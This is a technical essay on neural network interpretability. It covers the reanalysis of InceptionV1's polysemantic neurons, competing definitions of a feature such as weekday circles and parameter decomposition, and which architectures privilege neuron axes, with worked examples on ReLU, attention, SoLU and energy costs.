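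The first example was neuron 55 in layer 4e, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. No ordinary category includes just those two things, so the pairing looked arbitrary. Bau and colleagues had found similar units in the same layer of a GoogLeNet trained on places. One responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. They described these units as generalising over concepts, which is a much less worrying interpretation.

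The second example was a circuit, meaning a group of neurons and the connections between them. In this circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons that mostly detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" as a pattern over these neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

For example, suppose three neurons each detect a different breed of dog. A dog gives activations such as (1, 0, 0), while a car gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). A later neuron adds the three activations, subtracts 1.4 and applies a ReLU. The result is 0 for any one dog and 0.4 for a car, so the later neuron detects cars although none of its inputs is a car neuron. It would wrongly fire if two breeds appeared together, because their activations would sum to 2, but such pictures may be rare enough not to matter. This is superposition as described earlier, and it only works if some later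 neuron has the right weights to detect the pattern.

### The 2026 reanalysis

Cammarata, who helped find both examples, now thinks that both were errors. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, reports that the neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

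On this account, the earlier mistake came from feature visualisation, a method that starts with a meaningless image and gradually adjusts it to make a neuron more active. The result can contain details that raise the activation without being what the neuron mainly detects. InceptionV1's training images included a great many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images, and researchers mistook them for what the neuron mainly detected. Cammarata's team changed the settings so that the synthetic image activated the neuron more as real images do. They also looked at what suppressed the neuron most, which gives a second clue to what it detects.

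The V shape is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it predicts responses to other images, and the foxes and flames fit it. But such a label is easy to find after the fact, since many objects have a V in them somewhere. A stricter test would use images chosen beforehand: cats with flat, round faces, cars from angles that hide the V, and plain V shapes with no animal or car. If the neuron still responded more strongly to round-faced cats than to most plain Vs, the old description would be partly right. The evidence from suppression also needs some care, because InceptionV1 uses ReLUs, which turn both strong and mild suppression into zero. The neuron's output to later layers is therefore the same for a wheel as for anything else that silences it.

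Cammarata objects to the car circuit because nothing later in the network uses the combination. In the small example above, this would mean that the later neuron with the threshold of 1.4 doesn't exist. Without such a neuron, the pattern would be a side effect of what the "dog" neurons respond to, rather than a way for the network to represent cars. Leiphone reports that the team used AI agents to trace and cut the connections, and concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The synthetic images for these neurons had been full of dogs because the training set had far more dogs than cars.

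Leiphone adds that the signal from a car passes through these neurons and later reaches both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs. So later layers apparently use the neurons to recognise cars. The disagreement is over what information the neurons provide. It could be only that the object faces the camera, which later layers would combine with evidence of wheels and windows from elsewhere, or it could be a pattern that identifies cars by itself. One could test this by removing the car-specific pattern from the activations while keeping the general response to front-facing objects. If the network then recognised cars as well as before, Cammarata would be right.

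The failure of this example would matter because it was the only such circuit that the 2020 paper showed. Cammarata never saw another and doesn't know of anyone who has published one. Still, its failure wouldn't show that superposition is absent from the rest of the network. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped to represent interpretable features. That fits the idea that the features were spread over several neurons. It would also fit Cammarata's idea that the neurons had sensible meanings that earlier methods missed, because a neuron for V shapes would be useful for representing many things.

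### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata also trained new versions of the network, adding changes that engineers have introduced since the original to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new versions, with the same training data and model size. Cammarata blames the original's architecture, in which the later layers "overflow", and weak viewing tools that made the mess look worse. Better viewing tools can't account for the whole improvement, since Cammarata still gets messy deep layers from retraining the original architecture. Leiphone mentions a similar figure for modern architectures such as ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

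*Network Dissection* offers some independent support for the idea that architecture matters. Of the networks that Bau and colleagues compared, ResNet had the largest number of distinct concept detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This measure favours wide layers, because it counts concepts rather than the share of units with a meaning. Batch normalisation, which speeds up training by rescaling activations, raised AlexNet's accuracy slightly but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

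The retrained networks cover a 300-fold range of sizes, and Cammarata found them broadly legible at every size. Small networks have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones have several neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, one would expect small networks to combine unrelated things instead. Bau and colleagues had seen part of this pattern in AlexNet, where tripling the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units increased the number of distinct concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

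Leiphone describes a more extreme test on layer 3b, which Cammarata cut from 480 neurons to 10 before retraining the network from scratch. All 10 were interpretable but broad. One neuron for curves and loops replaced 10 earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected round shapes. No residual stream carries information around this layer, so everything had to pass through it.

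This result may be consistent with the theory, because the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues packed unrelated features together in superposition only when features were rare. Curves and round shapes are common in photographs (though less so at any one position), so the theory may predict that a network short of neurons would merge or drop them. The last layer is a better place to look for superposition, because a particular kind of car or breed of dog is absent from most images.

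### What an independent check would need

The figure of 99% to 100% depends on what counts as "easily interpretable", and Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. The viewing methods Leiphone describes end with a person or an AI agent looking at images and deciding whether they make sense together. Szegedy and colleagues used a similar test in 2013, and random directions passed it. If 95% of random directions in the retrained last layer also looked easily interpretable, we would learn very little about neurons from the result.

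The most useful control would therefore be to mix neurons from the new networks with random directions from the same layers and neurons from the original InceptionV1, and have people judge them all without knowing which is which. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their work on language models. The judges should also write each description from one set of images and use it to predict the neuron's response to others, including images that activate it only weakly. Otherwise they could always find a description broad enough to fit the images they had seen. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, criticised visualisation methods for assuming that each neuron detects only one type of feature, so a single synthetic image per neuron would not be enough.

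Running Network Dissection on the new networks, with and without a rotation, would take little effort and would give a number comparable with those from 2017. Its labels are words for things like lamps and legs, so it would probably underrate the networks, and it might well call the V-shape neuron a cat detector. Automated scores based on how well people can predict a neuron's response avoid fixed labels. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* used one of these scores and found that a layer's position and width affect its interpretability, so a fair comparison would have to match both. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. The hunch is easy to test for the image networks, at least, because Cammarata has put a retrained InceptionV1 online for anyone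 to browse.

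## What counts as a feature: a human concept, a direction or a unit of computation

Researchers can't settle whether a neuron detects one feature or several until they agree on what a feature is, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the literature has no consensus definition. The proposed definitions differ on whether three examples count as features: a curve detector, such as the neurons in InceptionV1 that fire for curves at a particular angle; a chemical regularity that helps a network predict how proteins fold but that no chemist has named; and the day of the week.

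### Functions, concepts and very large networks

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any. Under the most permissive, any function of the input is a feature. All three cases qualify, but so does an arbitrary combination such as "a curve or a Tuesday". Suppose *c* measures how strongly an image shows a cat and *k* how strongly it shows a car. The sum *c* + *k* and the difference *c* − *k* carry the same information as *c* and *k*, so this definition gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other. Yet *c* and *k* seem more basic than their sum and difference, which look like mixtures.

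A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. It includes curves and weekdays but excludes a chemical regularity that no scientist yet understands. Elhage and colleagues saw this as a drawback, since a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover an important chemical structure before any scientist understands it. The regularity would also become a feature once a chemist described it, even though the network had not changed. The definition is still convenient for experiments, because researchers can measure what people recognise. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) adopts a version based on what people can discern in tests of perception.

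Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Curves meet this definition, since curve detectors appear repeatedly in good vision models. The chemical regularity could meet it too, because the definition doesn't require a feature to be a human concept.

This definition is hard to apply. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) points out that we do not know when a network is "sufficiently large". If no existing network has a neuron for the chemical regularity, perhaps the regularity is not a feature, or perhaps the networks are too small. A larger network may not settle the question. In Cammarata's retrained image networks, small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car and larger ones had several for particular kinds, so "car" might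 count as a feature at one size but not at another. A large network might represent the day of the week with seven neurons, one per day, or with two neurons that together give a position in the cycle. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is "slightly circular", presumably because one must already know what a single property is to recognise a neuron that represents only one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) offers a variant in which features are whatever a network would ideally assign to single neurons if it had as many neurons as it needed. This avoids the question of size, but it replaces an experiment that someone could at least attempt with one that nobody can run.

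### Directions and circles

Much of the research on language models has instead relied on a geometric idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network's activation vectors are weighted sums of feature directions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which this is the best description of every concept, from a weak one that covers only some. They find good support for the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a concept's direction to the activations often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

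The curve detector fits easily, since a neuron is a direction along one axis. The chemical regularity could fit too, because a direction doesn't need a name. However, the space contains infinitely many directions, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which are features.

Weekdays are harder to treat as a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They defined a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to some of the inputs, and called it reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of "location", and breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. A circle's coordinates aren't independent, because however one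 rotates the axes, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the vertical one.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features. They reasoned that an autoencoder would cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions, so they grouped similar latents and looked at the shape each group traced out. In the language model GPT-2, three groups formed circles, for days of the week, months and years of the 20th century. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in a larger model, Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues could not say why they found so few other interpretable examples.

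They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as what day is two days from Monday:

| Model | Weekday questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

An experiment on Llama and Mistral moved the representation of the starting day or month to another point on its circle and set the rest of the activation at that word to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles, but its answers were only about as accurate as guessing.

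### A dispute about the word "linear"

An early version of the paper started an argument over whether such circles refute the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 formulation, wrote that the argument had conflated two claims. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly, meaning that when two occur together their vectors add, and when one becomes stronger its vector gets longer without changing direction. Olah considered the second claim much more important.

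A circular weekday feature can satisfy the second claim without the first. The activation vector would be

> *h* = *r*(cos *θ* · *u* + sin *θ* · *v*) + the vectors of other features

where *u* and *v* are directions at right angles, the angle *θ* gives the day, and *r* is how strongly that day is present. The weekday part adds to everything else, and doubling *r* doubles its length. The days don't combine with one another in this way, though. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each later day is about 51 degrees further round, then Monday plus Wednesday is a vector that points exactly at Tuesday and is 1.25 times as long. A model that had to record both days at once would need another arrangement.

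Engels and colleagues came to agree with this distinction. In a footnote to the later version of their paper, they call their circles linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace is not a line. The agreement required no new experiment, because both sides already accepted that the days of the week lay on a circle in a plane.

Older methods still work because each point on the circle has its own ray from the centre, so someone who wants to detect only Tuesday can treat it as an ordinary direction. But there are infinitely many rays, and nothing marks any one of them as a more basic feature than the rest.

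### Units defined by what the network does

The definitions so far mostly leave open whether the network uses a feature. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* suggests that a feature is a unit of data useful for later computations. This definition covers properties of the input, intermediate results and planned outputs, such as "open mouth" in a system that controls a body. Planned outputs fit poorly into any definition based on properties of the input.

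By this standard, a curve detector is a feature if later layers use it to build larger shapes. The chemical regularity counts if removing it makes the predictions worse, whether or not it has a name. Cammarata relied on the same idea in objecting to the old car circuit, arguing that nothing later in the network used the combination.

The weekday example shows how much more this requires. GPT-2's circle may have some function, but evidently GPT-2 can't do weekday arithmetic with it. Even in a model that can do weekday arithmetic, the calculation may not happen in the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Sheridan Feucht and others, which found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate. The swaps that Engels and colleagues made show that the model gets the starting day from the circle, but it could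 still do the addition another way.

A more radical approach is to look for units in the weights rather than the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved could be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but if we list all the network's weights as one long vector, the fact could still correspond to a single vector in that space. Changing the weights along that vector should alter the output when the fact is relevant to the input, and removing the vector should make no difference otherwise.

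Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the weights as a sum of components:

> *θ** = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_C

The components are trained to meet three goals. They must add up to the original weights. For any input, the few components with the largest estimated effects must be enough to reproduce the network's output. And each component should be simple, involving as few directions and layers as possible. Braun and colleagues concede that a neuron-by-neuron description would also be perfectly accurate, but it would be unnecessarily long and its parts would be polysemantic.

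The earlier triangle of legal text, recipes and weather reports shows the difference. The weights that place the three features in the plane form this matrix, with one column for each feature and one row for each neuron:

> 1  −0.5  −0.5
>
> 0  0.87  −0.87

Splitting the matrix by neuron gives two rows, and the network needs both to represent a recipe or a weather report properly. Splitting it into three matrices, each with one of the columns and zeros elsewhere, gives one component per feature. On a purely legal document, removing the recipe and weather components doesn't change the final output. Braun and colleagues applied their method to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues and found this solution, with each component matching one feature.

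Estimates of which components matter can be wrong, however. If one component adds 5 to an activation and another subtracts 5, both seem unnecessary because removing them together does no harm. But removing only one would ruin the output. A successor method, stochastic parameter decomposition (2025), therefore removes random selections of supposedly unnecessary components, wholly or partly, and trains the rest to preserve the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues made the test harder in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) by searching for the most damaging selection. They used this method to decompose a very small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, and found that many of the components were easy to interpret. In attention layers, the components typically spanned several heads.

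These newer methods split each weight matrix into pieces of the simplest possible kind. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains, each piece reads the input *x* along one direction *v* and writes along another direction *u*. Its contribution to the output is

> *g* × (*v* · *x*) × *u*

where *g* indicates how far the piece matters on this input. This closely resembles an MLP neuron, which also reads along one vector and writes along another, except that here the decomposition chooses the pair of directions. So an approach that began with weights arrives back at directions in activation space. A single piece can write only along a line, which means that a weekday circle would take at least two. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces into larger components, but they seldom needed it to make sense of them.

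Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote that before calling these pieces the network's real mechanisms, one would have to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks that aren't toy models.

### Vehicle and content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace some of the confusion to researchers' use of "feature" for two things that philosophers distinguish, the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the part of the system that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the information is about, such as curves or the Golden Gate Bridge.

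The distinction between vehicle and content helps to sort the definitions. Elhage and colleagues' three proposals all describe possible contents, since each defines a feature as something about the input. Directions and latents are vehicles. For the curve detector, the vehicle is a neuron and the content is a curve. For Tuesday, the vehicle is a position on a circle. Someone might find the vehicle for the chemical regularity, and show that the network depends on it, long before working out the content.

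Content and vehicles also raise different research questions. One question about content is whether a model represents facts about its user, and one about vehicles is whether it does so with single neurons or with other directions. The disagreement over the cat-and-car neuron was about content, because everyone meant the same neuron but disagreed about whether it stood for two objects or a V shape. Philosophers have several theories of what makes a representation about cats rather than cat-shaped things, and Williams and colleagues think some of these could suggest experiments. They also doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition.

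Some recent papers use a single meaning of "feature" throughout. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as "simply a subspace" of a representation and leave whether a given subspace means anything to be settled by further evidence. They list four other things that researchers call features: neurons, directions, the elements of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use the word for a sparse autoencoder's latents. The title would make no sense if the feature were the concept of coffee, but a latent that people have labelled "coffee" can respond to coffins.

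Other definitions require a link between part of the model (the vehicle) and what it represents (the content). Ronge and colleagues borrow a two-part test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. Under this test, part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept appears in the input and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Barez and colleagues similarly define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour associated with that concept. The structure can be a circle as well as a line.

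This definition is the most useful for experiments because it rules out a direction that merely correlates with a concept. It is less clear about whether the chemical regularity counts as a feature. Barez and colleagues say that a concept needn't have a natural human description, yet they also use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts. The regularity qualifies only under the first statement. In practice, researchers would have to specify the regularity well enough to identify inputs that contain it before they could check whether anything in the network predicts it.

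### Ring or spokes

Some disagreements about features remain even after people define their terms. One is whether the space between Monday and Tuesday means anything if the weekdays lie on a circle. Olah suggested a test: if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous two-dimensional feature rather than several separate ones. Engels and colleagues reported something like this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

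Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same kind of shift, but it was small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days about as far.

They also tested whether the model used the shift. They gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the representation of Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. So the model does represent the time of day, but apparently not in the gaps between the days.

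The gaps may represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tried sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences became less certain, most activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. This fits Olah's rule that a feature's strength should change the length of its vector, not its angle.

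Some earlier evidence had favoured a continuous ring. Daniel Wurgaft and others found that a model's answers changed smoothly as they moved its activations around the circle. Gupta and colleagues got a similar result when they intervened near the end of the network, but at layer 2 the effect came in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly in between. The smooth result near the end may reflect how the final layers turn activations into words more than how the model represents days.

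The evidence for seven separate states is fairly strong, though the steps are its weakest part. Part of the pattern comes from the scores the model gives to the weekday names, and researchers don't fully understand why small changes have little effect in some regions of activation space. The days of the week are also an easy case for the sceptics, since there are only seven and ordinary text rarely refers to anything between them. Colour would be a harder case because it varies continuously, but Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested it.

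## When the architecture gives the coordinates a meaning

A network's neurons deserve special attention only if their axes form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture or training sets those axes apart from other directions. We can use algebra to determine definitively whether the architecture does this in each part of a network. The algebra doesn't show whether features line up with the privileged axes, and Elhage and colleagues regard a privileged basis as only the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

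### A test for privileged axes

Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W* to get *z* = *Wx*, applies a nonlinearity *f*, and multiplies the result by a second matrix *V*:

> *y* = *V f*(*z*)

To describe *z* with different axes, we replace *W* with *RW*, where *R* is an invertible matrix. The nonlinearity now receives *Rz*. The change is harmless if we can adjust *V* so that *y* stays the same for every input, and we can do this if

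> *f*(*Rz*) = *R f*(*z*)  for every *z*

because replacing *V* with *VR*⁻¹ then cancels the *R*. Without a nonlinearity, every *R* passes the test, so no axis is special. If only a few pass, the axes are privileged.

ReLU fails the test for a rotation of 45 degrees. When *z* = (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate *z* anticlockwise, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

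Replacing *R*⁻¹ with another matrix doesn't repair the difference either. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, use a more general condition, *f*(*Rz*) = *B f*(*z*), in which *B* can be any invertible matrix, but no *B* satisfies it here. ReLU gives (1, 0) for both (1, −1) and (1, 0). After the rotation, it gives (1.41, 0) for the first and (0.71, 0.71) for the second, and *B* can't turn (1, 0) into both.

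With ReLU, the only changes of basis that the next layer's weights can undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. For example, ReLU(3*z*) = 3 ReLU(*z*), so we can triple a neuron's activation and divide its output weights by three without changing the network's output. An activation of 10 in one neuron is therefore not necessarily "stronger" than an activation of 1 in another. We can't flip a neuron's sign in the same way, because ReLU(−2) is 0 while −ReLU(2) is −2.

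With tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1, the situation is reversed. We can flip a neuron's sign, because tanh(−2) = −tanh(2), but we can't rescale it, because tanh(4) is about 1 and 2 tanh(2) is about 1.9.

If we reverse both the linear input's vector *r* and the output vector *w* of a SwiGLU neuron, its activation changes sign, but it adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream. It is therefore arbitrary which of the neuron's poles counts as positive. More generally, we can multiply *r* by any nonzero number and divide *w* by it without changing the neuron's output. The two poles are still different, but a claim that positive poles are more readable than negative ones would be meaningless without a rule for choosing the signs.

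### Attention heads and the residual stream

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much of the second position's value the head copies. The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. If we double the first coordinate of every query and halve the first coordinate of every key, these vectors become (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), and their dot product is still 5. More generally, the dot products stay the same if we apply any invertible matrix to the queries and the transpose of its inverse to the keys.

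This freedom is a problem for researchers who measure angles. The queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we triple the first coordinate of all queries and divide the first coordinate of all keys by three, these two queries are about 37 degrees apart, but the model computes the same function. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any quantity that changes in this way is a property of how the weights are written, not of the function the model computes.

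Many models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the choice of basis. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. A change of basis must now give the same result whether it comes before or after these rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that such a change can rotate and rescale each pair's plane but cannot mix planes. Rotary encoding therefore privileges the planes but no axes within them. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 (the entries in a 128-by-128 matrix) to 128 (two for each of 64 planes).

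The architecture gives the coordinates of an attention head's values no special meaning. The head averages the values and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Both steps are linear, so the output matrix can undo any invertible change of basis applied to the values. Some models save memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that those heads must also share any rotation of the values.

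The residual stream would be equally free if layers read it directly, but they usually read it through a normalisation step. RMSNorm, a common choice, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so it turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If we first rotate (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis, we get (5, 0), which RMSNorm turns into (1.41, 0), and rotating back gives (0.85, 1.13) again. This works for every rotation, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length, but it doesn't work for unequal stretching. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, but we can move those constants into the next matrix. Since all layers add to the same stream, they must all use the same rotation.

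| Part of the network | Changes of basis that leave its function intact | What the architecture privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any invertible matrix | Nothing |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering; positive rescaling of each neuron | Each axis and its sign |
| tanh neurons | Reordering; flipping signs | Each axis, but not its sign |
| SwiGLU neurons | Reordering; multiplying the linear input by any nonzero number | Each axis, but not its sign |
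| RMSNorm, constants moved out | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling | No axis |
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix, with the matching change to the keys | Nothing |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | Rotation and rescaling within each plane | Planes, but no axes within them |
| Values | Any invertible matrix | Nothing |
| Residual stream | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, the same at every layer | No axis |

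In a standard transformer, the MLP neurons are the only coordinates discussed here that the architecture privileges individually. This limits *GaugeQuant*, a method that rotates a model's activations so that they can be stored with less precision. It can absorb a rotation of the values into the weights, but it can't fully absorb a rotation of the MLP neurons, because the rotation won't pass back through the nonlinearity.

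The table doesn't cover training, which may favour some axes even where the architecture is neutral, for instance because of how the optimizer updates the weights. Training can also make some equivalent versions of a network more likely than others. Tripling a ReLU neuron's input weights and dividing its output weights by three doesn't change the network's function, but it does change the size of the weights, and many training methods penalise large weights.

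### Removing a ReLU

If ReLU makes the axes special, removing it should make the neurons no more interpretable than other directions. Godfrey and colleagues checked this by repeating the rotation test on image networks. One was ResNet-50, a classifier that normally applies a ReLU at the end of each block. In the normal network, rotating the axes reduced the number of units that matched a labelled concept. When they retrained the network without those ReLUs, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased the number of matching units.

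This is good evidence that the nonlinearity causes the alignment. However, the networks without it had far fewer units that matched a concept in any basis, so there was less alignment to lose. The result also doesn't contradict Cammarata's high opinion of modern image networks, because the outputs of a ConvNeXt block are not neurons in the sense of units read after a nonlinearity.

Godfrey and colleagues also measured how closely two networks agree neuron by neuron. If each feature had its own neuron, two networks that had learned the same features would match after reordering and rescaling their neurons. The researchers trained pairs of small image classifiers, each about 91% accurate, from different random starting points, then connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. Accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at every layer but one when the connection could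 only reorder and rescale neurons, and by almost nothing when it could apply any linear map.

So single neurons account for much, but not all, of what the two networks have in common. Features that lie between the axes would explain the gap. The same gap would appear if one network had a single neuron for cars and the other had several for different kinds of car, since reordering can't match one neuron to several.

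### Softmax linear units

Ordinary transformers privilege their neurons' axes, but many of their neurons still look polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to encourage alignment by changing the nonlinearity. Their replacement, SoLU, is

> SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

where softmax gives each neuron a share of 1 that grows exponentially with its input:

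> softmax(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂) + …)

SoLU reduces a neuron's output more when other neurons are also active. The input (4, 0, 0, 0), which lies along one axis, becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but is spread over four neurons, and it becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a length of 1. A feature spread over many neurons therefore shrinks much more than one with its own neuron.

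SoLU alone made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU eliminated this loss in performance. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the vector to a standard size.

Some members of the team examined 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that activated it strongly and had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, they found one for 33% and 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could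 easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement even in the smaller models.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that LayerNorm had brought superposition back. If SoLU shrinks a pattern spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge it again before it reaches the next matrix. They checked a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples, this time without blinding. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to left or right after LayerNorm than before it. Researchers who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could miss these features and think they fully understood the layer.

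They considered the loss and recovery of performance circumstantial evidence for superposition, but I would expect something similar without it.

Suppose ten neurons each represent one feature and all ten features are present. SoLU would cut each activation to about a tenth, so the layer would lose useful information even though no features overlapped. LayerNorm may also have helped by keeping activations at a convenient size, which was the original reason for adding it. The team later lost confidence in the scores as well, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many when weakly active.

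### The cost of mixing

A different argument for alignment comes from neuroscience, where firing rates can't be negative and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that, under certain conditions, energy use is lowest when each neuron represents only one factor.

Suppose two neurons record two independent factors, *e*₁ and *e*₂, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep its activity from going below zero. Compare a neuron for one factor with a neuron that mixes both:

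> *z* = *e*₁ + 1
>
> *z* = 0.8*e*₁ − 0.6*e*₂ + 1.4

The mixed neuron needs a baseline of 1.4 because both factors can take their worst values at once. Both neurons have the same variance, ⅓, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The energy, or average squared activity, equals the variance plus the square of the baseline, which gives 1.33 for the unmixed neuron and 2.29 for the mixed one.

For any number of neurons and factors, the lowest possible energy for a given set of weights is

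> (1 + *a*²/*σ*²) *C* + *a*² Σ |*M*ⱼₖ| |*M*ⱼₗ|

Here each factor ranges from −*a* to *a* with variance *σ*², *C* is the total variance of the neurons, and *M*ⱼₖ is the weight of factor *k* in neuron *j*. The sum covers every neuron and every pair of different factors. If *C* is fixed, only the sum can change, and it is zero exactly when no neuron mixes factors.

Whittington and colleagues extended the result to networks that receive only mixtures of the factors and have to reconstruct them. The published proof contained an error, and the corrected version requires each neuron's activity to be a linear function of the factors. Their counterexample shows why. Rotate the two factors by 45 degrees to get *u* and *v*, and use four neurons:

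> ReLU(*u*), ReLU(−*u*), ReLU(*v*), ReLU(−*v*)

Every neuron now depends on both factors, yet the total energy is half that of the best linear arrangement, because a neuron that can switch off needs no baseline. Four neurons for the positive and negative sides of *e*₁ and *e*₂ would use exactly the same energy, since *u*² + *v*² = *e*₁² + *e*₂². Minimizing energy therefore does not favor unmixed neurons in this example.

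This weakens the argument as applied to real ReLU networks, whose neurons can output zero in this way. SwiGLU neurons can go negative, so they don't need a baseline either. The extended theorem also assumes at least as many neurons as factors, which rules out superposition.

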